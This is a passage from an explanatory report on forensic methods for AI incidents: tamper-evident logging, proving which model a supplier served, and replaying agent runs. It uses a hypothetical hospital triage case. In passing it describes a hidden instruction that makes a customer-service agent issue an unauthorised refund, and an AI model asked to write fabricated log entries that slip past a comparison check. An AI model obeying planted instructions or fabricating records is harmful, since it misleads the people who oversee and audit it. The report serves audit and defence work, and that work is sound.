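| Timestamping authority | The authority's signing key and clock | Both sides accept the authority and need to know that a record existed by a certain date |
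| Transparency log | The log's operator, or outsiders who check it | Both sides accept the log and someone watches it |
| Public blockchain | That the network keeps running and nobody can rewrite its past | The sides never agreed on anyone to trust |

*Write-once storage*, which some cloud services offer, prevents a file from being changed or deleted for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. It would probably stop the hospital's records clerk from adding a nurse's review, but the patient's lawyer would still have to trust the hospital to produce the right store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says more generally that an append-only log run by the operator may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator.

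A *timestamping authority* signs the fingerprint along with the date and time. This is cheap and simple, and would reveal an edit made after 9 April. It is weaker against forks, because the hospital could have two different fingerprints signed on 3 March and choose later which to show, unless it also had to give one to someone else that day.

A *transparency log* helps with this by publishing its entries, but its operator could cheat too. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) acknowledges that a dishonest operator could show different versions of a log to different people, and therefore treats each log as a trusted third party. One remedy is to have outside *witnesses* check that entries are only added, never changed or removed, and countersign the log's root. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, a public log for software signatures, has witnessing built in. Its entries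 don't include a time, according to NVIDIA, so a user who needs to prove a date has to get a timestamp elsewhere.

Somebody also has to read the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts software maintainers when someone signs a release in their name. Without such an alert, a suspicious entry could go unnoticed in the public log for months.

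Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain removes the need for the two sides to agree in advance on whom to trust. This is true of where the fingerprint is stored, but the reader still needs to know which account belongs to the hospital's recorder. They say the operator should publish the account beforehand, because otherwise an operator could anchor two histories from two accounts and reveal only one. The blockchain stores no content, so if the hospital loses the letter, it can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

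A blockchain seems unnecessary for the hospital because it already has a counterparty with different interests, the supplier. Every evening, the hospital could send the supplier a fingerprint and also have it timestamped. The supplier could send back a fingerprint of its own. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme in which machines record each other's latest hashes, so that rewriting one log would contradict the others. This exchange would fail if the hospital and the supplier colluded against the patient, but a third party's timestamp would still limit when they could have made the change.

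Standards for this are only partly ready. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published *SCITT Architecture* (2026), a general architecture for transparency services. It compares registering a document with having it notarised. The group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, includes well over a dozen individual proposals for recording AI agents' actions, but the group had adopted none of them by late November.

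### Unaltered, complete and true

All these methods protect *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed the record since it was written. An investigator also cares about *completeness*, whether every relevant event was recorded, and *truth*, whether each entry was accurate when it was written. A log can have integrity without being complete or true. If the triage program recorded a score of 4 when the model had returned a 2, hashing would not reveal the error.

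*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hash chain can fail to detect records that were false when they were written. The researchers added a hash chain to the software of the coding agent aider, then made the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

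Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent and found tool calls missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected the message and saved neither the message nor the rejection. The records looked complete, and the researchers discovered the gaps only because they had kept a separate record.

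Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures can't reveal actions an agent leaves out of its log. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and doesn't log it. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, so checking the log alone can't establish which history took place or whether every email had permission.

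Numbering events can make missing ones detectable. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing recorders at points an agent can't avoid, such as its calls to the model and its tools, and numbering the events at each point in sequence. If event 57 follows event 55, event 56 is missing. This only works if each event gets its number before anyone can suppress it, and it can't detect actions that bypass these points.

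Anyone labeling a protected record honestly would therefore claim fairly little about it. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, one of the individual proposals to the IETF, would forbid users of its format from suggesting that a valid record's inputs are true or complete.

### Comparing two records

A second record helps if it is written independently of the first. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent log is signed, chained and valid, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the records reveals a problem that no check on the agent's log alone could find, but the firm needs more evidence to explain it, such as the identity of the program that connected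 to the gateway.

Investigators should check each record against the other, since an event missing from the agent's log suggests an omission and one found only in that log suggests a fabrication. They also need to know whether the outside record is complete. In another of Zhao's cases, the firm lost an hour of permission records while moving them to new storage, so a permission missing from that hour may still have been granted.

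This makes some claims much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose the hospital says that a nurse reviews every letter with a score of 4 or 5. If the nurses' log is complete, one such letter without a logged review disproves the claim. Confirming it requires an independent list of every letter that received those scores.

Dai and colleagues measured how well a second record works in practice. Their software logged all messages between each coding agent and its model, the programs the agent started, and the files it changed. A simple comparison of this log with the agent's own record caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed.

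In a stricter test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting data. They made 84 new runs with a different company's model and altered one item in each of 66 copied records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, although it found genuine gaps in 15 of them. By contrast, in an earlier set, an AI reader given only the agent's record recognised 49% of the altered copies, and panels of three people recognised 37%.

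The comparison rules need careful design. In a test on 115 other altered records, the comparison detected 109 but initially flagged 37 of the unaltered originals, mostly because of one harmless feature of the way agents' runs end. The researchers reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after seeing the data, so that figure is less convincing than the later test. They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that would escape detection. Newly written text never escaped, but repeating a genuine sentence from the same record worked all 35 times. After the researchers changed the rule so that each logged item could match only once, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

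An operator who controls both records could falsify both, so the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched. For the hospital, the equivalent is the supplier's log of each request and reply, which would show whether the model really returned a 2.

Copies of the messages are not always enough, because the messages can be false. In another experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the agent's record received it, so the log of messages contained the same false result. The log of programs revealed the change in all 11 affected runs because it had recorded the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. That log would not have revealed a change to the rest of the output.

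Every night, the hospital could compare the triage log with the scanning system, the supplier's log and the booking system. A letter that was scanned but has no score may have gone missing, and an appointment without a score may mean that a program bypassed the recorder. The comparison is stronger if different people administer the systems. It would still not catch a mistake that all the systems copied, such as an appointment made for the wrong patient because the original letter had the wrong name on it.

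## Proving which model produced an output

The hospital's record for R-7706 names the model that scored the letter, but the name came from the supplier. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a customer asks for a model by name and receives text. If the supplier had replaced the model in February, the hospital's record could be complete and unaltered but still name the wrong model.

### Why a version name is weak evidence

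Suppliers can save money in many ways without changing the model's name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several, including switching to a smaller model at busy times, skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off part of a long input, and returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request. Suppliers can also *quantize* a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. This makes it cheaper to run but often slightly less accurate.

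*One Token Is Enough* cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't statistically match those of the published weights. Services that forward requests to other companies acknowledge that those companies quantize models to different degrees.

A mismatch can be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped its software from choosing the most likely words. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses cases in which a service's behaviour changes but the supplier still considers it the same model. The supplier could then honestly report the same version name before and after the change.

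### What a deployer can do at once

*Attestation* is verifiable evidence that a specific model version and configuration produced a given output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want it to include a timestamp and cover any retrieved data. They consider it a tool that investigators lack, and note that the AI Act points towards the need for it but doesn't define a mechanism. For R-7706, it would link the reply received at 09:14:09 to the exact weights, settings and instructions, including any that the supplier added.

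The hospital can't produce that evidence alone, but it can reduce the uncertainty. It can *pin* the version, which means requesting a dated release instead of a general name. It can also hash its configuration every day, including the instructions, the settings and any documents the model can retrieve. If the hashes from two days match, an investigator can rule out the hospital's configuration as the reason scores changed between them.

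A *bill of materials* lists the system's parts, with versions and hashes where possible. It should include any other company's model that the supplier's service relies on, since that company could change its model without the hospital knowing.

The hospital can also send a fixed set of invented letters every day and compare the scores with those from the day it approved the model. If a replacement model would score 10% of such letters differently, the chance of missing the change with 50 test letters is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it would score only 1% differently, the chance is about 61%, and sending the same 50 letters again the next day helps very little. Using 300 letters would reduce that chance to about 5%. Scores can also differ slightly when nothing has changed, so the hospital needs to know how much they normally vary.

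### Comparing many outputs statistically

A *distribution test* compares how often a service gives each answer with how often a trusted source does. *One Token Is Enough* uses one-token answers to trivial prompts. Suppose a trusted copy of a model answers "blue" 60% of the time when asked to name a colour. If the service answers "blue" in only 35% of 200 attempts, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

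Such tests need no help from the supplier and can cost very little. They work best when the two models are quite different. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* reports that one tool, LLMmap, told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight specially written queries. It also cites Cai and colleagues, who concluded that tests using outputs alone do not reliably detect subtle substitutions. Karvonen and colleagues note that one test, which typically needs 100 reference answers for each prompt, could not reliably detect 8-bit quantization.

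A dishonest supplier can also adjust its outputs to pass a test. Karvonen and colleagues quantized a model and then changed its temperature until its words were, on average, as probable as the original's. A detector that relied on that average then did little better than chance.

Detection is harder still if the supplier reroutes only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed:

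queries = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one substituted answer reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. In a test on a very small model, q was 0.37 for 4-bit quantization on one kind of prompt. At that value of q, if the supplier reroutes 10% of requests and the hospital accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution, the hospital needs about 81 queries. On another kind of prompt, the apparent signal came entirely from answer length and disappeared once the test excluded length.

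The hospital has no trusted copy of its supplier's model. It could compare new answers with those it collected when it approved the model. This could reveal a later change, but not whether the original was the model the supplier advertised.

### Regenerating the tokens with the same seed

Anyone who has the weights can run a much stricter check. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the software then uses random numbers to choose among the tokens. A *seed* fixes those random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, uses this to predict almost exactly what an honest supplier would have written:

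1. The supplier generates a reply using an agreed seed.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the checker adds the random noise that the seed produces and finds the token with the highest total.
4. If the supplier chose the same token, the position scores zero. Otherwise, it scores the gap between the two totals, up to a fixed maximum.
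5. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the normal range for honest runs.

Suppose the trusted copy gives these totals for the urgency score in a letter:

| Next token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 5.0 |

The checker expects a 2. If the supplier returned a 4, the gap is 0.3, which might be due to rounding on a different chip. Repeated gaps of 3 or 4 would be hard to explain by rounding.

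In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A 300-token batch from a 4-bit model scored worse than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the basic version of the method couldn't detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens, when honest runs on different types of chip set the normal range.

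Because the method needs this many tokens, it is better at checking a service than at checking a single short reply. The hospital's model produces about a dozen tokens per letter, so collecting 300 tokens would take about 25 letters and collecting 5,000 would take over 400.

The supplier's only extra work is to use the agreed seed. The check takes little computation because a model can read a finished reply several times faster than it can write one. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a similar check takes about 1% of the original computation. The hospital would save much less because its letters are long and its replies short, so most of the original computation goes into reading.

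The checker needs the weights and has to know how the supplier chooses tokens. At temperature 0, which the hospital uses, the choice involves no random noise, so the checker doesn't need a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature 0 to audit five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and checked about half a million tokens. Groq's results were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised.

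The other three companies diverged more, but two of them used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference but doesn't show that its answers are worse.

### Activation fingerprints

*Activations* are the intermediate values a model computes while producing its output. They can differ even when the chosen token is the same, so they provide more information than the token does. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, the supplier uses a shared random rule to compress the thousands of activations at one position to a few numbers, which it sends with the reply. The checker runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, compresses its activations in the same way, and measures the distance between the two results.

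This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens, so it could check a single hospital reply. Detecting subtler 8-bit changes took up to about 20 tokens. When the supplier and checker used the same kind of chip, less than half a byte of data per token was enough to detect those changes over a batch of 32 tokens. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, reports detecting changes to models, prompts and precision with no errors in its own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold failed to detect quantization.

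A more basic weakness is that a fingerprint may show only that the model *could* have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A supplier could write the reply with a cheap model, run the finished text through the advertised model, and send the genuine fingerprint from that second run.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating this way saves nothing, because the supplier still has to run the full model. This seems a little too strong, since they also say reading finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. A supplier with a cheap enough substitute might still save money on long replies. Checking the tokens as well would make this much harder.

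### Committing to logged values

The methods above that give the strongest evidence require a trusted copy of the model, which a closed supplier won't hand over. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose that the supplier do the rerunning itself and prove the result:

1. The supplier publishes a hash of its full-precision model, which commits it to those weights without revealing them.
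2. For every request, it logs the logits behind each choice and sends the customer a hash of that log with the reply.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and asks for proof only after receiving the replies.
4. The supplier reruns each audited request on the committed model, following the same choices, and proves how far the logged logits are from the recomputed ones.
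5. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens show a large distance.

For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded a chosen limit at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% with 8-bit quantization, and 11% when a much smaller Llama model replaced it. With strict thresholds for individual replies, audits caught 42% to 99% of substituted replies, depending on the model and task, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of quantized ones. Guo and colleagues estimate fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 honest replies, but they extrapolated this from a statistical model because they tested only a few thousand replies and saw no false alarms.

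Logging reduced the supplier's throughput by at most 1%. Proving one reply took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so the scheme is practical only if audits are rare. Guo and colleagues' prototype ran the proofs inside a secure area of an Intel processor, although they present the scheme as avoiding trusted hardware.

The audit also assumes that a cheating supplier wants to save money, cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't recognise the auditor. A supplier that mistreated only one customer might meet the first of the audit's assumptions, but would meet none of the others.

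### How many audits are enough

Suppose 5% of responses come from a substituted model, and an audit always recognises a substituted response. One random audit misses the substitution with probability 0.95. The probability that 59 independent audits all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substituted response. This works about as well for two million responses as for 2,000.

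If an audit recognises a substituted response only with probability *d*, and a share *s* of responses come from the substitute, the number needed for a 95% chance is:

audits = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *s* × *d*), rounded up

The next table uses this formula with a perfect audit and with the lowest detection rates that Guo and colleagues measured:

| Share of responses affected | Perfect audit | Substituted model, 42% detected | 8-bit quantization, 1.3% detected |
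|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 | 1,151 |
| 5% | 59 | 142 | 4,608 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 | 23,043 |

A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses has about a 45% chance of flagging an honest supplier at least once in 59 audits. The hospital should therefore treat a single flag from such a test as a reason to audit more.

The supplier must not be able to predict which responses the hospital will audit. Even then, the audits provide little evidence about any one letter. If the hospital audited 59 of the 2,000 letters it sent on 3 March, there was about a 3% chance that R-7706 was among them.

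### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a supplier prove that a committed model produced an output without revealing the weights. The customer can check the proof without trusting the supplier or having a copy of the model. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for most uses. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a seven-billion-parameter model.

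Proving which model produced an output takes much less computation than it used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November, introduced FlashProve. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a proof takes up 18.8 MB.

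By default, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. This would suit the hospital unusually well because the urgency score is a single digit and the temperature is 0. A long letter might exceed the token limit, however. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if a supplier cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

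Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a whole reply, including how the model chose each token and why it stopped. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request on a 32-billion-parameter model. At that price, the hospital would pay $128 a day to prove all 2,000 letters, or less than $4 to prove 59 random ones. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, so for now it suits models whose weights are public.

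Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can vary between runs. The proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the one suppliers normally run. The top token differed from the ordinary version's at 13.7% of positions for Sable's main test model, and at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions for FlashProve's on two sets of text. A supplier would have to serve the whole-number version to customers, or it would sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer.

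Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project, tries to avoid this by leaving the supplier's software unchanged and proving that random pieces of the computation fall within normal rounding error. With its default settings, a supplier could skip just under half the computation in every response and still pass. Detecting cheating on a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion. Generating one proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the work required for a large commercial model is still uncertain.

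### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The processor hashes what it loads there and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If that includes the model's weights, a customer can check the signature and compare the hash with one the supplier published earlier. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on servers that must pass this kind of check before they can decrypt data.

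Confidential computing adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 chips with careful configuration, and 30–40% with standard software settings. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found a loss of 4–8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that replies took about 21–30% longer.

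The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the supplier. Song notes that this means trusting the manufacturer's secret keys, built-in software and protection against *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Song adds that the approach works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. For a hospital that mainly worries about careless updates or cost-cutting, trusting a chip manufacturer seems a reasonable compromise.

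### What a customer of a closed model cannot prove

The hospital can run only the first two checks in this table without its supplier's help:

| Method | What the supplier must provide | What a pass would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test letters | Nothing | The scores on those letters have not changed |
| Distribution test | Nothing, if the hospital has earlier answers | The answers as a whole look the same as before |
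| Regenerated tokens | Weights, method of choosing tokens, and usually the seed | A batch of replies fits the stated model |
| Activation fingerprints | Weights and fingerprints | The stated model processed the text |
| IMMACULATE | Published hash, logs and proofs on request | The supplier probably isn't cheating on a large share of requests |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Published commitment and a proof | The committed model gives this output |
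| Secure hardware | Signed hash from the chip | The sealed server loaded this software and model |

If the supplier provides none of this, the hospital can't prove which model scored R-7706. The supplier could sign a statement naming the version, which might help the hospital enforce the contract. But Song objects that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

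It's also too late to obtain most of this evidence for R-7706. Even if the supplier now proved that version A gives the letter a 2, version B might give it a 2 as well, since there are only five possible scores. Without a commitment or a signed hash from 3 March, the proof shows only that version A could have produced the score.

Even a commitment made in time identifies the weights only by a fingerprint, so the hospital still needs evidence that someone tested those weights for safety or accuracy. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary, describes proving which version is running as technically tractable and says such proof would let users check whether outside evaluators had tested the same model. For this check to work, the evaluators would have to publish the fingerprint with their results.

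Song's first version excludes content from models other than the main one, such as separate safety filters and models that summarize reasoning text, unless the supplier commits to those models too. If a filter had changed the score after the main model produced it, a valid proof for the main model would not reveal the change.

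## Replaying an incident

The hospital's investigators want to know whether letter R-7706 would get a 2 again, and what would have changed the score. Sending the letter just once more proves little, because the same model can score the same letter differently from one minute to the next.

### Why identical requests get different replies

Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit, identical requests often get different replies. The differences come from how computers round numbers and how suppliers share their chips among customers.

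Computers store the numbers in a neural network to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1,004 at each step and rounds that to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, then rounds their sum from 1,008 to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes adding the same eight numbers in random orders and getting 102 different totals.

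The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Suppliers process many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the chip divides up the work according to the batch's size. In a similar example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a chip with a single request splits a sum between two processors, which add it in pairs. With four requests, each processor takes whole sums and adds them from left to right. The score for a hospital letter could therefore depend on how many other customers' requests arrive at the same time.

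The differences are tiny and matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. But once one token changes, the model continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that replies often matched for hundreds of tokens under changing load, but most had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

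The hospital's model returns only about a dozen visible tokens, but it first generates hidden reasoning text, during which a small difference can grow enough to change the score.

### The cost of deterministic inference

The standard fix is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, a widely used program for running models, soon gained a similar mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Users can also set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable above temperature 0.

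One request that needs a repeatable reply can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second, but the whole batch slowed to about 415 when one of them needed a repeatable reply. Their system writes every reply at full speed, then rechecks those that must be repeatable in batches of fixed size and rewrites from the first mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting. Zhao and colleagues instead process each prompt alone and pad later batches to a fixed size. This was 15% to 324% faster than the standard way of making replies repeatable, although padding wastes computation when few requests are running.

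Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatability only for the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model among chips. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by comparing logits bit by bit. Three of the four configurations matched every time for Llama 3.1 8B, but none did for Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the logits doesn't necessarily change the chosen token. Qin and colleagues' own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a formal proof, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of SGLang and vLLM.

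A deterministic mode would help the hospital's investigators reproduce the score only if the supplier had already been using it on 3 March. If the supplier switched it on in May, 20 reruns would agree with each other but might all differ from the original reply. The reruns also wouldn't show how close the decision was, because even a borderline letter would get the same score every time.

### Playback and re-execution

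*Playback* reruns the surrounding software with the stored responses from the model and tools. It can reconstruct exactly what the software did without calling the model. *Re-execution* calls the model again, so each run is a new sample, and many runs give a distribution of the model's behaviour.

For R-7706, playback would feed the stored reply ("Urgency 2. Routine follow-up. No warning signs.") to the triage program and check that the program reads a 2 and requests a routine appointment. This could expose a fault in the hospital's software, but it wouldn't show why the model gave that reply. Re-execution could show how often the model now gives the letter a 2, but it would generate new replies rather than examine the one from 3 March.

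ActiveGraph, Nakajima's agent software, has two playback modes. Both look up each stored response by a hash of the complete request, so an edited prompt can't receive an old response. In strict mode, ActiveGraph repeats the run, compares each new event with the recorded one, and reports the first difference. In permissive mode, the default when loading a run, it makes a new call for any request that has changed. A permissive run can therefore mix recorded and new responses, and an investigator has to check which are which.

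Strict playback works only if the code between the calls gives the same result each time. Code that reads the clock directly, for example, can pass in permissive mode and fail in strict mode. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, set out four conditions for a valid replay:

1. The task, starting state, program code and configuration are the same as in the original run.
2. Given the same state, input and response, the software always takes the same next step.
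3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the system's state.
4. The replay software returns a stored result only after checking that the request has the right content and comes at the right point, and it checks the hash of each step it reconstructs.

The model doesn't have to be deterministic, because playback never calls it. Investigators can also combine the two procedures by playing back a run up to a chosen step and calling the model from that step on.

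Luan and colleagues tested this combination on 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents doing web tasks. Rerunning from scratch reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts. Playing back the steps before the failure and then running the agents live reproduced it in 81%. Playback helped more in long runs. It raised the rate by about 10 percentage points when it covered two or three steps and by about 26 when it covered nine or more. An AI judge decided whether two failures were the same, and a manual audit found that it sometimes missed matches.

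They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each at temperature 0. In 39 of the 54 cases, at least one repeat failed. So if an engineer edits an instruction, reruns a failed task once and sees it succeed, the edit may not have fixed anything.

### Testing a fix against a recorded incident

Engineers can also use playback to test new code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that a developer marks. An engineer then chooses which of these to run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs.

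In one of six invented incidents, an agent reads a request for about $1,000 of shares as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test feeds that mistaken order to the trading tool and checks that the tool refuses it. In all six incidents, the original code failed tests of this kind, while the fixed code passed, as did versions of it with harmless edits. All three versions failed a test that used stored responses for everything, including the tool, because the new code never ran.

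Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools. Their tests detected 51 of them, and none of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. No test built from those recordings could have detected 110 of the changes, because each recording contains only one input. The models were simulated, and the same people wrote the incidents, fixes and tests, so the results show that the method works but not how many real faults it would catch.

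The hospital could use this method without help from its supplier. Suppose it drafts a booking policy that sends any letter mentioning certain symptoms to a nurse, whatever the score. The investigators can play back the model's reply to R-7706, run the new policy live in a test copy of the booking system, and see whether the letter reaches a nurse. If it does, the policy would have caught the model's mistake.

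### Changing one thing and running again

To test a suspected cause, an investigator has to change it and see whether the outcome changes. In *counterfactual replay*, the investigator restores the state before a step, changes one thing, runs the component from there many times, and compares the results with those from an unchanged version.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can replay an agent's run from a given step in five ways: let the model decide again with nothing altered, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation, or switch to another model from that step on. Since the agent may behave differently each time, the software compares how often the bad outcome occurs and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

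In Shah's example, a message to a customer-service agent hides an instruction to refund the full price. The agent obeys in four steps: it finds the order, decides to pay, sends the money and confirms the refund to the customer. Redoing the confirmation changes nothing, because the money has already gone. Redoing the decision prevents many of the refunds. Redoing the harmless order lookup also prevents some, because the agent then has to decide again. Shah's rule therefore selects the latest step where redoing it still clearly changes the outcome.

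This rule can't divide responsibility between two mistakes that cause a failure only together. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. In these cases, the software estimates each step's *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution across every combination of the other steps being held fixed or redone.

Shah tested both methods on small artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model, the software correctly identified the middle step as the cause. In another model, which failed only when two steps both went wrong, it gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step almost nothing. The shares added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are simple and known, but not how accurate they are for real agents.

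### Checking that the restored state is right

A comparison is only as reliable as the state it starts from. Shah says the software reports an *action-match rate*, which measures how often a replay repeats the recorded actions, but the paper gives no figure for it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that this figure is missing and argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for a failure should measure how faithful the replay is. In a small test, they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of four comparisons matched, whereas all 34 calls matched on a system they controlled.

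Restored copies need to be compared with the original run as well as with each other. In another test, which involved no language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a program whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The differences arose because the saved states omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed all of them. The final grade was the same in every run, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

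Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They replayed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs and compared the printed output, database changes and test results. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the additional matches had previously differed only in printed text. When the comparison left out printed text, 66 runs matched with the documented settings and 70 with the resets.

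Two reconstructions can have the same output and database contents and still behave differently afterward. In one such case, Liu and Lu made the same password-reset request in both reconstructions. The replies were identical, but the two databases ended up with different data because the random number generators were at different positions. An investigator who plans to continue a run live needs to restore everything the next steps will use, including anything that left no trace in the output.

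Replay also needs an unchanged version for comparison, because restarting an agent can change the outcome by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether AI models could repair a failed run by replacing one action. From the same restored point, they ran five continuations with the new action and five with the agent's original action, and counted only the difference in success rates. Before each test, their software confirmed that it had reproduced every earlier observation byte for byte. The highest-scoring of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points.

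### The copied-in note

Suppose the family doctor copied a note from the previous year onto the first page of R-7706. The note says that the patient's symptoms have settled. The new, urgent symptom is on the second page. The investigators suspect that the old note caused the model's error.

They prepare two versions of the letter, one exactly as sent and one without the note. They use the recorded instructions and settings, request the same model version, and disconnect the test from the booking system. They send each version 20 times, alternating between them so that a change in the supplier's load or software would affect both about equally.

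| Version | Runs with a score of 2 | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
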